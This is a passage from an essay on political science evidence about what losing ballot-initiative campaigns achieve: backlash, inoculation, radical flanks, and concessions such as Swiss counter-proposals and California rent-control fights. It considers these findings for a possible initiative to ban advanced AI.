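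Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz acknowledge that other recent research found spending for a measure to be effective, as well as spending against it. A survey experiment shows people an argument once or twice, whereas a campaign can repeat it for months. *How People Make Up their Minds* (Barbieri 2025) found that advertising in Swiss campaigns could change people's votes, but mainly among the politically sophisticated and only when they saw a lot of it, which a group with a small budget may be unable to afford.

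Opponents of a measure can look for a flaw in its details, or invent one, instead of attacking its central idea. In Nevada, they claimed that people who lent a gun to a niece while hunting with her would become criminals, although the measure exempted such loans. Mellman says the measure still lost votes because of the claim. In Washington, opponents of labels for genetically modified food complained that the measure exempted too many foods, as if they wanted a stronger law.

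Money may not be enough to answer such attacks. The Maine campaign spent nearly $6 million and its opponents about $1 million. The opponents argued that the exceptions for hunters were too narrow and that a New York billionaire was trying to run the state. In *The Christian Science Monitor*, the political scientist Mark Brewer of the University of Maine warned gun control advocates about looking like outsiders from the big city. A 2014 Maine proposal to ban hunting bears with bait, traps or dogs had similarly lost an early lead. It was ahead by 48 to 44 percent in a June poll, but 53 percent of voters rejected it in November.

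The sponsors of all these measures wanted to win and could choose a moderate text. A complete ban on developing some technology would give opponents much more to attack. Opponents might turn people against the cause as well as the text, or build an organization that outlasts the campaign.

### What politicians learn from a defeat

Six weeks before the Maine vote, Brewer, a political scientist who follows the state closely, thought support for background checks might fall further but predicted that the measure would still pass comfortably. It failed, and if he misjudged its support, many legislators probably did too. After the vote, they could compare a poll of 509 people with a count of more than 760,000 ballots.

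How a legislator reacts should depend on the result she expected. Suppose that a measure gets 42 percent, and that three legislators want to know how many voters would support a law like it. The first had trusted a poll that found 70 percent in favor. The second had seen the same poll but knew that popular measures often fall by 20 points, so she expected 50. The third had ignored the poll and thought the idea was a fringe cause with 25 percent support. Each of them gives the vote twice as much weight as her earlier estimate, because far more people took part and the choice was real. For the first legislator, the new estimate is

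(70 + 2 × 42) / 3 ≈ 51 percent

| Legislator | Estimate before the vote | Estimate after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the poll | 70% | 51% |
| Discounted the poll | 50% | 45% |
| Thought it was a fringe cause | 25% | 36% |

Suppose each legislator will introduce a bill if she thinks at least 55 percent of voters support it, and will agree to a committee hearing if she thinks at least a third do. The first legislator would have introduced a bill before the vote but won't now, while the third will now agree to a hearing she would have refused before. The vote doesn't change what the second legislator does. Overall, the campaign has gained a hearing and lost a bill.

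These numbers are invented, and real legislators don't calculate like this. But the example shows why a defeat can help a cause that politicians thought had little support and hurt one they thought was popular. The Swiss vote on abolishing the army seems to have helped its cause, since the 36 percent in favor shocked the country's leaders. The Maine vote probably hurt its cause. The campaign's spokesman said after the defeat that the campaign had built a statewide movement, but legislators had also learned that a proposal with 61 percent in the polls could lose. A group that plans to lose therefore has a reason not to publicize favorable polls beforehand, because they raise the result politicians expect.

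Politicians also have to decide why people voted no. Voters might not care about the problem, or they might care but dislike the remedy, distrust the sponsors or misunderstand the text. Swiss researchers survey voters about their reasons after national votes, and found that many who voted against the population cap shared its sponsors' concerns. Without such a survey, opponents can describe a defeat as a rejection of the whole cause, and sponsors will struggle to show otherwise.

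### What voters learn about each other

A published result also shows voters what other people think. Someone who privately favors a ban but assumes that almost nobody agrees may speak up after learning that 36 percent of the country voted for it, while someone who thought a policy was common sense may go quiet after it loses. Psychologists call beliefs about other people's views perceived norms, and distinguish them from a person's own attitudes.

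The closest evidence concerns the Supreme Court decision that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States in June 2015. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied it in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017). In an experiment before the ruling, participants who read that the court was likely to rule in favor thought that Americans supported same-sex marriage more, and became somewhat more supportive themselves. Tankard and Paluck also surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling. After it, people thought that other Americans were more supportive, but their own attitudes didn't change.

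It's unclear how far this applies to a lost vote, because the court ruled in favor of the cause and its decision changed the law. A ruling by nine judges is also indirect evidence of public opinion, whereas a ballot result is a count of people's choices, so a vote might well change perceived norms more than a ruling does. The direction of that change would again depend on what people had expected. If personal attitudes are as stable after a vote as they were after the ruling, a defeat will mostly affect what people are willing to say in public, and a campaign can't count on it to change their minds.

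### When a close defeat keeps an issue alive

Once politicians know how people voted, they have to decide whether to take up the issue. *Pandora's Ballot Box* (Buisseret and Van Weelden, 2022) models this decision mathematically. In the model, two parties, Left and Right, always disagree about a traditional issue such as taxes, and a new issue divides the supporters of each party. Voter i gains p if the winning party shares her view on the traditional issue, and gains bᵢ if the new policy becomes law, where bᵢ is negative if she dislikes the policy.

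Each party adopts the position on the new issue that it thinks most of its own supporters prefer, but it can be wrong because nobody knows exactly how opinion has shifted. If a vote on the issue is binding, both parties must accept the result, and the issue drops out of the next election. After a non-binding vote, the parties use the result to work out what their own supporters think and then choose their positions again.

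A defeated initiative is close to a non-binding vote, since legislators can usually still pass the policy voters just rejected. Officials can also have some discretion after an initiative passes. Seven weeks after Nevada's background-check measure passed, the state's attorney general said it couldn't be enforced because the FBI refused to run the checks, according to Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases Initiative (2014)*.

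Suppose two equally large parties oppose a new policy because each thinks its supporters oppose it. The policy then loses a non-binding vote.

| | Close defeat | Heavy defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Yes vote among Left supporters | 60% | 36% |
| Yes vote among Right supporters | 30% | 14% |
| Total yes vote | 45% | 25% |
| Left's position afterwards | In favor | Against |
| Right's position afterwards | Against | Against |

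After the close defeat, Left learns that most of its supporters want the policy and starts to support it. The parties now disagree about the policy, so it matters in the next election. A Right supporter will switch to Left if she cares more about the policy than about taxes, which in the model means bᵢ is larger than p. After the heavy defeat, both parties learn that they were correct to oppose the policy, and it does not affect the next election.

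In the model, a party that is likely to lose on the traditional issue can gain from a non-binding vote on a new issue that splits its stronger opponent's supporters. It can gain most if its own supporters agree about the new issue and the two parties aren't far apart on the traditional one. A campaign might therefore find an ally in a weak party that had shown no interest in its cause.

Buisseret and Van Weelden don't test their model statistically, and they assume that party leaders decide whether to hold the vote. They give examples of issues that returned after a defeat. Quebec held independence referendums in 1980 and 1995. Scottish voters rejected independence in 2014, and Scotland's first minister announced plans for a second vote in 2022. In both places, the losing side already had a large party committed to the cause. A campaign with no party behind it would first have to do well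 enough among one party's supporters to change that party's position, and a measure that gets 25 percent of the vote is unlikely to do that.

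## Backlash, inoculation and stronger opponents

A campaign that fails to win over a party could leave its cause worse off. Voters might turn against the cause, opponents might build an organization they wouldn't otherwise have built, or legislators might make it harder to put the next initiative on the ballot. People call all three backlash, but the evidence for each is different. They also differ from the ordinary loss of support before a vote, which may only mean that people hadn't thought about the measure when they were first polled.

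### Opinion backlash

Researchers have looked hardest for opinion backlash over gay rights, where commentators often predicted it. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion of a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo, so a two-point dip that disappears within a month doesn't count.

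*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 2,402 people recruited online each read a randomly assigned news story. In two invented stories, Oregon legalized same-sex marriage, through its courts in one and its legislature in the other. A third story covered a gay pride parade, and a fourth covered gun control as a comparison. Participants then said whether they supported same-sex marriage, how important the issue was to them and how warmly they felt toward gay people. Those who had read about gay rights were no more hostile than those who had read about guns. This was true even of evangelical Christians, who earlier research had suggested were especially likely to react.

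A single invented story might be too weak to anger anyone, but Bishin and colleagues also found no backlash after a real event. In June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal law against same-sex marriage and allowed such marriages to resume in California, and they put the same questions to a new sample in the following days. A survey taken that soon would miss a slow reaction, but *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (Williams Institute, 2016) compares surveys from before and after legalization and also found no large or long-lasting backlash.

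Other researchers have found backlash in particular places. According to Courthouse News, Eric Hehman's team analyzed about a million responses to online bias tests over 12 years. Antigay bias was already falling, and it fell about twice as fast in states after they legalized same-sex marriage themselves. In the 15 states that hadn't done so before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, bias rose after the ruling. People may resent a change more when outsiders impose it. A defeated initiative imposes nothing, so these studies of victories probably exaggerate the risk of backlash for a campaign that loses.

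### Equal rights amendments that passed and failed

The closest test of a losing campaign comes from the 1970s, when many American states considered amending their constitutions to declare that men and women have equal rights. *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (Wheaton, 2022) compares how attitudes changed in states that adopted an Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) with how they changed over the same years in states that didn't.

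After passage, the share of men in the adopting states with favorable views of equality fell by about 15 percentage points from about 56 percent, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?* Women became slightly more favorable. Wheaton's explanation is that people care what their children and neighbors believe, so when a new law moves society away from their values, they express those values more strongly to counteract it.

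The arguments before the vote might have annoyed men as much as the law did. To separate the two effects, Wheaton used the states where an ERA reached the ballot and lost.

| Comparison | What it measures | Change in men's attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| ERA lost at the ballot vs. ERA never on the ballot | Effect of the campaign | No significant effect |
| ERA passed vs. ERA lost at the ballot | Effect of the law | Backlash |

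The first row comes close to a comparison with no campaign at all, which studies of narrow wins and losses can't provide. It suggests that a group can campaign for an unpopular law and lose without turning people against its cause.

The result offers limited reassurance, though, because voters defeated ERAs in only a handful of states, among them New York and New Jersey in 1975, so a moderate effect could easily have escaped notice. States without a vote also saw campaigning, since a national fight over a federal ERA was under way, and by the end of the decade 88 percent of Americans had heard of the amendment. Wheaton therefore measured the effect of adding a state campaign to a prominent national one. By contrast, an initiative to ban advanced AI might be the first serious argument on the subject that many voters hear.

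Wheaton also reports backlash after nearly every major American social law of the past half-century, which is hard to reconcile with Bishin's findings. They disagree mostly about laws that took effect. If Wheaton is right, a sponsor who planned to lose but accidentally won would risk more backlash than one who lost as planned.

### Inoculation

A losing campaign could also hurt its cause without angering anyone, by teaching voters how to answer its arguments. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that exposes the body to a weakened germ.

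William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He studied widely held beliefs that few people had ever heard challenged, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He expected these beliefs to be fragile, much as someone raised in a germ-free room would easily fall ill.

In a 1961 experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis first showed students that there were arguments against one of these beliefs. This threat gave the students a reason to prepare a defense. They then saw a few brief, weak objections, each with a rebuttal. Two days later they read a full-strength attack on the belief. Other students got only arguments for the belief before the attack, or no preparation.

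| Preparation | Later attack | Average agreement with the belief (15-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 12.6 |
| None | Yes | 6.6 |
| Supporting arguments only | Yes | 7.4 |
| Weak objections with rebuttals | Yes | 10.3 |

The attack lowered agreement by 6 points among unprepared students and by 2.3 points among inoculated students. Supporting arguments alone gave little protection. McGuire and Papageorgis also found that inoculation helped students resist objections that the rebuttals hadn't covered. That makes inoculation more worrying for campaigners, because a later campaign might not overcome it by finding new arguments.

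Later experiments found smaller effects on more ordinary subjects. A 2010 meta-analysis that pooled dozens of tests found that inoculated people resisted attacks better than unprepared people by 0.43 standard deviations. The average inoculated person therefore resisted better than about two-thirds of unprepared people. Inoculation was also more effective than supporting arguments alone, by 0.22 standard deviations.

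Inoculation can also work during an election. In South Dakota's 1986 US Senate race, Michael Pfau and Michael Burgoon gave voters messages that raised and answered likely attacks on their preferred candidate. Attacks then did less to change those voters' minds.

A badly argued losing campaign could meet all of McGuire's conditions for inoculation. Suppose a ballot measure to ban advanced AI defines its terms carelessly and predicts disaster by a particular year. Opponents run advertisements that quote the worst passages and rebut them. Four years later, a different group proposes a carefully written safety law, and voters assume the same objections apply.

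No published study appears to have tested this directly, and there are reasons to doubt the effect would be large. McGuire's students always got a rebuttal along with the weak argument. If opponents think a measure is too hopeless to fight, voters may hear the weak argument without a rebuttal. Inoculation also protects a belief someone already has, but many voters have no settled view on AI regulation and some already favor it.

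The delay is probably the biggest difference. In the meta-analysis, protection declined when the attack came more than two weeks after the inoculation. Ballot campaigns on the same subject are usually years apart. Opponents can remind voters of the old arguments, but then most of the protection may come from the reminder rather than the earlier campaign.

A researcher could test the idea fairly cheaply by showing one group a weak campaign with opposing advertisements, a second group the same campaign without them, and a third group nothing, then presenting all three with a stronger case some months later. Until someone does this, the risk of inoculation is a good reason to argue carefully in a losing campaign but a weak reason not to run one. Sponsors can also use inoculation themselves by raising and answering the other side's best objections early.

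### Opponents who organize

Opponents can become stronger even if nobody changes their mind. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues argue in *Elite Mobilization* (2020) that much of what journalists call backlash against gay rights is the work of leaders and donors who opposed those rights all along.

Their main example is Iowa, where the state's supreme court legalized same-sex marriage in April 2009. In November 2010, voters removed three of the justices, the first removals in 48 years of such elections. Newspapers described a public revolt, but nobody had publicly connected the ruling to the judges' election until August 2010, when Bob Vander Plaats, who had lost the Republican primary for governor, started a campaign against them. The campaign raised $990,851 from six contributions, and almost all of the money came from outside Iowa. In comparable races in other states, about 62 percent of the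 money was local. The organizers also got more than 100 pastors to speak against the judges before the vote.

The donation records show who paid for the campaign, but they don't prove that the ruling left ordinary voters' opinions unchanged. Bishin and colleagues acknowledge studies that found support for gay rights fell after earlier court decisions. Still, a few rich opponents were clearly enough to cause trouble. But they were responding to a defeat in court and might have ignored a proposal with no chance of passing.

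Landlords in California did respond to proposals that lost. The AIDS Healthcare Foundation, a nonprofit that runs clinics and pharmacies, sponsored rent-control initiatives in 2018, 2020 and 2024. All three targeted the Costa-Hawkins Rental Housing Act, which bars cities from capping rents on vacant units, single-family homes and most newer apartments (Los Angeles Times, *Proposition 33, the rent control statewide ballot measure, is rejected by California*, 2024).

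| Initiative | Proposal | Yes vote | Opponents' money compared with supporters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 10 (2018) | Repeal Costa-Hawkins | 41% | About 3 to 1 |
| Proposition 21 (2020) | Let cities cap rents on most homes more than 15 years old | 40% | About 2 to 1 |
| Proposition 33 (2024) | Repeal Costa-Hawkins and stop the state from limiting local rent control | 40% | More than 2 to 1 |

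Supporters raised about $25 million in 2018, while opponents raised more than $70 million. In 2024, the supporters' total was $40 million, all but $600,000 of it from the foundation, according to Bartholomew (2024) in *California voters reject Prop 33 in win for multifamily landlords*. The 2024 spending ratio comes from CalMatters (2024). The yes vote that year was 39.98 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 33, Prohibit State Limitations on Local Rent Control Initiative (2024)*.

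Support barely moved in six years. If the first campaign had strongly inoculated voters, the later measures should have done worse, unless something else was pushing support up. If it had won people over, they should have done better, particularly in a state where, CalMatters reports, nearly a third of renters spend more than half their income on rent. The milder text of 2020 didn't raise support either. But the flat results could hide effects that cancelled out, because the three electorates were different and the legislature passed a statewide limit on rent increases in 2019, which may have reduced demand for anything stronger.

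The opponents did change tactics. In 2024 the California Apartment Association, which represents landlords and led the campaign against Proposition 33, sponsored Proposition 34. This initiative required certain health care providers to spend almost all of their revenue from a federal drug discount program on direct patient care. The AIDS Healthcare Foundation fitted the criteria, which covered only providers that had spent more than $100 million over ten years on anything other than direct patient care and had run apartment buildings with at least 500 serious violations.

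Bartholomew reports that the landlords wanted to stop further rent-control initiatives. Proposition 34 passed with 50.9 percent of the vote, a margin of about 257,000 votes out of 14.5 million, according to the California Secretary of State's *Official Declaration of the Vote Results on State Ballot Measures* (2024). Reason's *California's Rent Control Initiative Goes Down in Flames* suggested on election night that Proposition 33 could be the foundation's last initiative.

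After three attempts, the campaign's share of the vote was unchanged, and a law now targeted its only large donor. The campaign had also lost some potential allies. CalMatters reports that legislators known for supporting new housing opposed Proposition 33, as did the editorial boards of major newspapers, some of which objected to the sentence limiting the state's future powers. Alexandra Alvarado of the American Apartment Owners Association told Times of San Diego that a third defeat sent "a strong message", although she expected supporters to try again.

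The foundation wanted to win, and $40 million is enough to frighten an industry. A long-shot campaign with a small budget would probably provoke less backlash. But any campaign that depends on one donor and plans repeated attempts risks a similar reaction, especially against an industry that, like AI, already funds its own campaign groups.

### New rules for later campaigns

Proposition 34 targeted one sponsor. Legislators can instead make initiatives harder for everyone by requiring more signatures, allowing less time to collect them, or raising the share of the vote needed to pass.

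Matsusaka (2025), in *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955–2024*, counted 78 constitutional amendments proposed by state legislatures to restrict initiatives and referendums, of which voters adopted 44. Legislatures proposed only 17 amendments to make the process easier, of which voters adopted 14. If losing campaigns provoked restrictions, one might expect legislators to act after a run of initiatives they disliked. Matsusaka found little evidence that they were reacting to past results or trying to prevent future ones, though he allows that his measures of these motives may be too weak. Republican control of the legislature was the best predictor.

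His count leaves out ordinary laws, which don't need voters' approval. In 2023, Democratic legislators in California proposed a law that would have cut the time for collecting initiative signatures from 180 days to 90. Its sponsors were annoyed by business groups that had used ballot measures to delay or overturn state laws. The legislature removed all the important provisions before passing the bill.

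In the best-known recent cases, legislators were worried about campaigns that could win. In August 2023, three months before a vote on abortion rights, Ohio's legislature tried to raise the threshold for passing constitutional amendments from 50 to 60 percent. MultiState, a government-relations firm, notes that polls put support for the abortion measure at about 58 percent. Voters rejected the higher threshold and then passed the abortion measure.

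The closest example of restrictions on ballot initiatives after a loss is in Florida, where an abortion-rights amendment got 57 percent in 2024, short of the 60 percent it needed. MultiState describes a bill from the following year, HB 1205, that would limit sponsors to one proposal per election cycle and make them post a $1 million bond. Legislators had good reason to fear that campaign because most voters had supported it, and they would have much less reason to fear an initiative that got 25 percent.

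Voters sometimes protect the initiative process. In August 2026, Missourians voted 80 to 20 percent against a plan that would have required amendments proposed by citizens to win in every congressional district in the state. The risk from a single hopeless initiative therefore seems small. But if legislators did respond with new rules, those rules would burden every group that uses initiatives, including moderates who had nothing to do with the losing campaign.

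### Radical groups that help moderates

Moderates might also benefit from a more radical group within their movement. Sociologists call such a group a radical flank, and disagree about whether it helps or hurts the rest of the movement.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the first group as less radical by comparison, identified with it more and supported it more.

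Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London. Surveys before and after the protest linked greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

Radicals usually lose support because of their tactics. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, also involving Willer and Feinberg, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters' cause. Such tactics could still help moderates if people can tell the groups apart. A moderate AI safety organization with its own name and proposal might gain from the contrast, but if voters think of everyone worried about AI as a single group, the moderates could lose support along with the radicals.

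A more serious problem for deliberately losing campaigns is that Simpson and colleagues, who also varied the radical group's aims separately from its tactics, found that extreme demands didn't increase support for the moderates when the tactics were conventional. An initiative to ban advanced AI would likewise combine an extreme demand with a conventional tactic, collecting signatures for a vote.

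The experiments measured support for organizations rather than laws. Voters or legislators might still find a modest AI law more acceptable after considering a complete ban, even if they think no better of the people proposing it.

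## Concessions won by the threat of a vote

A government that dislikes an initiative can pass a milder law before the vote, in the hope that the sponsors will withdraw or that voters will decide the milder law is enough. A company can also deal with the sponsors directly, as OpenAI did with Common Sense Media over a California measure on children and AI. For a campaign that won't win, this is the most concrete benefit available, because the law changes. But it probably depends on opponents thinking the campaign might win, which is a problem for sponsors who expect to lose.

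### What opponents will give up

Suppose an initiative would cost an industry an amount L if it passed. It passes with probability p, and the campaign against it costs C. If the sponsors withdraw in return for a concession, the industry avoids both the risk and the campaign, so the most it should concede is

p × L + C

In an invented example, L is $500 million.

| | Serious initiative | Hopeless initiative |
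|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 40% | 2% |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $200 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the opposing campaign (C) | $50 million | $2 million |
| Largest concession worth making | $250 million | $12 million |

The campaign cost is lower in the second column because the industry doesn't need $50 million of advertising to beat a measure with almost no support. If it were nervous enough to spend that much anyway, the most it would concede is $60 million, less than a quarter of what it would concede to the serious initiative.

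Legislators who oppose an initiative face a similar choice, but they risk losing control over the law rather than money. They may concede something even if the sponsors won't withdraw the initiative, because passing a milder law gives unsure voters a reason to vote no. If a concession lowers the chance of passage from p to q, it is worth up to (p − q) × L. In the example, cutting the chance from 40 to 15 percent would be worth $125 million, while cutting it from 2 percent to zero would be worth only $10 million.

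An initiative with almost no chance of passing could still have some bargaining power if it threatened an industry with enormous losses. With a 2 percent chance of passing, the industry's loss if it passed (L) would have to be about $12.4 billion to justify a $250 million concession, which isn't absurd for a proposal to ban a large industry's main product. But an industry with that much at stake might prefer to spend the money on reducing the chance of passage even further.

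Sponsors could also threaten to put the measure to another vote. If the results were independent, five attempts with a 2 percent chance each would have an almost 10 percent chance of producing at least one win. The actual chance is usually lower, because many of the same voters will object for the same reasons each time. California's rent-control campaigns, for example, got 40 or 41 percent of the vote three times in a row.

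The sponsors have a minimum price too. Suppose that those behind the hopeless initiative value its passage at $500 million, think the public debate is worth $20 million, and would have to spend another $3 million to finish the campaign. In millions of dollars, they should refuse any concession worth less than

0.02 × 500 + 20 − 3 = 27

This is more than twice what the industry will offer. A group that mainly wants a debate has little to bargain with, and it would lose much of the debate by making a deal.

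### What opponents know about the odds

Opponents can only act on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process* (Matsusaka, 2012) reviews two models that differ on this point. In the first, by the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber (1996), legislators know what voters want and concede just enough to keep every credible initiative off the ballot. An initiative is credible only if it would move the law toward the position of the median voter, the person in the middle when all voters line up by their views. Legislators can ignore any other initiative, including one that is sure to lose.

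In the second model, by Matsusaka and Nolan McCarty, legislators are unsure what voters want. They may make concessions to an extreme group because they can't rule out that it would win a vote, moving the law away from what most voters want.

This gives the sponsors of a long shot some room to bluff. If opponents in the example above think the sponsors are equally likely to have a 40 percent or a 2 percent chance of winning, they will act as if the chance were 21 percent, which raises their expected loss from $10 million to $105 million. A sponsor who tells reporters that the group only wants to start a conversation loses this advantage. Keeping quiet may not work for long either, because opponents can commission polls and donors will want to know the plan.

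A group that is able to force a vote can win concessions before it starts a campaign. DeFacto's *Fluch oder Segen*, an article on Swiss gender-equality policy, notes that the mere possibility of a veto referendum can help a group get its interests into a bill. But the group has to be capable of calling one, so a small organization that has never run a successful signature drive can't expect the same treatment.

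### Counter-proposals and withdrawals in Switzerland

Swiss authorities can answer an initiative with two kinds of counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival constitutional amendment, which appears on the ballot alongside the initiative unless the sponsors withdraw it. An indirect counter-proposal makes a change below the constitutional level, usually in an ordinary law.

Sponsors have good reason to accept either kind of counter-proposal, because initiatives rarely pass. *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz*, a report on the year 2014, counts 16 successful initiatives in 164 votes since 1946. Caroni and Vatter cite estimates that about half of direct counter-proposals pass and that indirect ones almost always take effect. They add that referendum campaigns are expensive and that earlier research found negotiations over most initiatives.

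Some of these bargains changed a great deal. In 1975 campaigners launched an initiative for equal rights for men and women, but later withdrew it in favor of a direct counter-proposal, which voters accepted in 1981. The federal government and cantons then removed discriminatory rules from their laws. A 2009 amendment on complementary medicine, also a counter-proposal, brought some treatments back into compulsory health insurance after years of resistance. Both counter-proposals won by clear majorities, so the authorities were probably right to think the original initiatives might pass.

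Bargaining can take a long time. The Swiss Fishing Federation filed an initiative to restore rivers and lakes in July 2006 and withdrew it in May 2010, after parliament had adopted an indirect counter-proposal. Année Politique Suisse's *Initiatives populaires lancées d'année en année depuis 2007* lists it as the only withdrawal of 2010. At the end of that year, 17 filed initiatives were still waiting for a vote. A four-year negotiation isn't very attractive to a group that thinks advanced AI could arrive within a few years.

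NZZ am Sonntag (2025) cites the Glacier Initiative as one that achieved a lot by obtaining a counter-proposal. The article was about the Young Greens' "environmental responsibility" initiative, which forecasters expected to fail clearly and which even young people opposed. The group's co-president, Magdalena Erni, took comfort that people were talking about climate protection again, but a University of Bern study had found that hardly any initiative had received so little coverage.

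### Rohner's count of concessions

To find out how often Swiss federal initiatives achieve anything, Rohner (2012) rated 262 of them on a scale from 0 to 5 in *Die Wirksamkeit von Volksinitiativen im Bund 1848–2010*. All were initiatives to change part of the constitution, and the first was filed in 1892.

| Level | What happened | Initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parliament declared the initiative invalid, or the sponsors withdrew it and got nothing that took effect | 22 |
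| 1 | Voters rejected the initiative and no counter-proposal took effect, or the sponsors withdrew it for a counter-proposal that voters rejected | 116 |
| 2 | Voters rejected the initiative, but an indirect counter-proposal took effect | 41 |
| 3 | The sponsors withdrew it for an indirect counter-proposal that took effect, or voters chose a direct counter-proposal over it | 49 |
| 4 | The sponsors withdrew it for a direct counter-proposal that voters accepted | 16 |
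| 5 | Voters accepted the initiative | 18 |

*The descriptions leave out a few special cases. Level 4, for example, includes two initiatives that stated only a general aim and led to an ordinary law.*

Rohner counts levels 2 to 5 as having some effect on the law. They contain 124 initiatives, or 47 percent.

Indirect counter-proposals were difficult to find. The Federal Chancellery lists every direct one, but it mentions indirect ones only when the sponsors withdrew their initiative, and it omits many that other official documents describe. According to Caroni and Vatter, Rohner searched government documents, the closing provisions of the initiatives, newspaper articles and the academic literature. She asked whether a law was connected to the initiative in its timing, procedure and content, and examined 54 initiatives or groups of initiatives individually.

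These judgments must have been difficult. In January 1921, for example, voters rejected an initiative to abolish the military justice system. Rohner lists the military penal code of June 1927 as an indirect counter-proposal to it, which puts the initiative at level 2. The government had responded to the initiative in 1918, so a connection is plausible, but the code came nine years after that response and could have had several other causes.

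When Rohner was in doubt between two levels, she chose the higher one. She also couldn't observe what the authorities would have done without an initiative. A recent example shows how this could mislead. In early 2025 the campaign group Operation Libero stopped collecting signatures for an initiative to make the government negotiate quickly with the European Union. NZZ am Sonntag pointed out that the negotiations had finished long before. If the group had filed its signatures a year or two earlier, the same talks might have looked like a concession.

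An error in the other direction is also likely, because a legislature may take up an idea years after rejecting it. So although the 47 percent figure comes from a careful count of legal changes connected to initiatives, it is only a rough guide to how many changes the initiatives caused.

### The rate for initiatives that lost

The overall figure combines defeated initiatives with those that passed and those whose sponsors withdrew them. A group that expects to lose needs to know how often the defeated ones won concessions, and Rohner's appendix contains enough detail to separate the three outcomes.

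| What happened to the initiative | Initiatives | Some effect on the law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters accepted it | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| Sponsors withdrew it | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Voters rejected it | 155 | 47 | 30% |
| Other outcomes, such as invalid initiatives | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 262 | 124 | 47% |

Sponsors got something from 47 of the 155 initiatives that voters defeated, or 30 percent. In 41 of those cases, they got what Rohner calls a small success, an indirect counter-proposal that took effect even though the sponsors didn't withdraw their initiative. In the other six, voters accepted a direct counter-proposal instead. The authorities made no counter-proposal to 92 of the 155 defeated initiatives.

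Withdrawal had a much better record, but this does not mean that sponsors should always withdraw. Many withdrew because they had received a good offer. Of the 47 initiatives that sponsors withdrew for an indirect counter-proposal, 45 led to a change that took effect. Direct counter-proposals were riskier, since voters rejected 6 of the 20 for which sponsors had withdrawn their initiatives.

The 30 percent probably overstates what a deliberately losing campaign can expect. Many of the 155 initiatives were moderate demands that sponsors had hoped would pass and opponents had reason to worry about. Rohner didn't rate initiatives by their chances beforehand, so her tables can't provide a separate figure for long shots. Neither can Caroni and Vatter's data, because their "catalyst" category excludes any initiative that led to a successful counter-proposal.

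The individual cases are mixed. The army's opponents forced votes on abolition twice, the second time in 2001, and Rohner records no counter-proposal to either initiative. She does record counter-proposals to the heavily defeated 1997 initiative to ban arms exports and to several failed initiatives on nuclear power and genetic engineering. A second attempt to ban arms exports, in 2009, got no counter-proposal. The authorities evidently had more to offer on arms exports than on the army, because they could tighten export rules slightly but could not easily offer a partial abolition of the army.

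A proposal's distance from the mainstream might therefore matter less than whether a milder version of it exists. That would help campaigns about AI, since many laws are possible between a complete ban and no regulation.

### Concessions when every initiative failed

The simple model does not fully explain how Swiss concessions changed over time. According to Caroni and Vatter, no initiative passed between 1948 and 1982. If legislators had judged p by that record, they would have offered very little. Yet Rohner's yearly figures show that the authorities made counter-proposals to 33 of the 47 initiatives (70 percent) settled from 1964 to 1981.

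Initiatives later became more dangerous to the authorities, and concessions became less common.

| Period in which the initiative was settled | Initiatives | Direct counter-proposal | Indirect counter-proposal | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 to May 1987 | 69 | 20% | 48% | 68% |
| May 1987 to 2010 | 114 | 9% | 34% | 43% |

Counter-proposals became less common partly because the voting rules changed. Until 1987, voters couldn't vote yes to both an initiative and its direct counter-proposal. People who wanted change had to choose between them, which could leave the existing law in place even if most voters disliked it. Once voters could support both, a direct counter-proposal could no longer be used to split the vote for change. But indirect counter-proposals also became less common, and the new rule doesn't obviously explain that. The share of initiatives that passed rose to 21 percent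 between 2004 and 2015.

The model may explain some of this. If the authorities offer concessions to the most threatening initiatives, those initiatives lose support or disappear from the ballot, and the remaining record makes all initiatives look hopeless. Fewer concessions would then lead to more defeats for the authorities. Swiss politicians may also have made concessions for reasons the model leaves out, such as a habit of seeking agreement or a belief that the sponsors had a point. In that case, an initiative that is unlikely to pass might win more concessions than its odds suggest, at least in Switzerland.

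Wolf Linder thinks that about a third of initiatives affect the law despite withdrawal or defeat, while the Swiss political scientist Claude Longchamp puts the share at half. Rohner's comparable figure is between the two, at 40 percent, if the 18 initiatives that passed are not counted as successes.

Caroni and Vatter found that 45 of 137 initiatives launched between 1987 and 2015, or 33 percent, won concessions without passing. They recorded 14 direct counter-proposals, of which voters accepted seven, and 37 indirect ones. For the years after Rohner's study, they searched the web for each initiative's title and the word "counter-proposal". They counted indirect counter-proposals as successes without checking that each took effect, reasoning that nearly all do. Estimates range from a third to a half depending on the method, but none shows how many of these laws would have passed anyway.

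### American legislatures and the threat of an initiative

In the United States, researchers can compare states that allow ballot initiatives with states that don't. This comes closer to a no-campaign baseline, although the states may differ in other ways.

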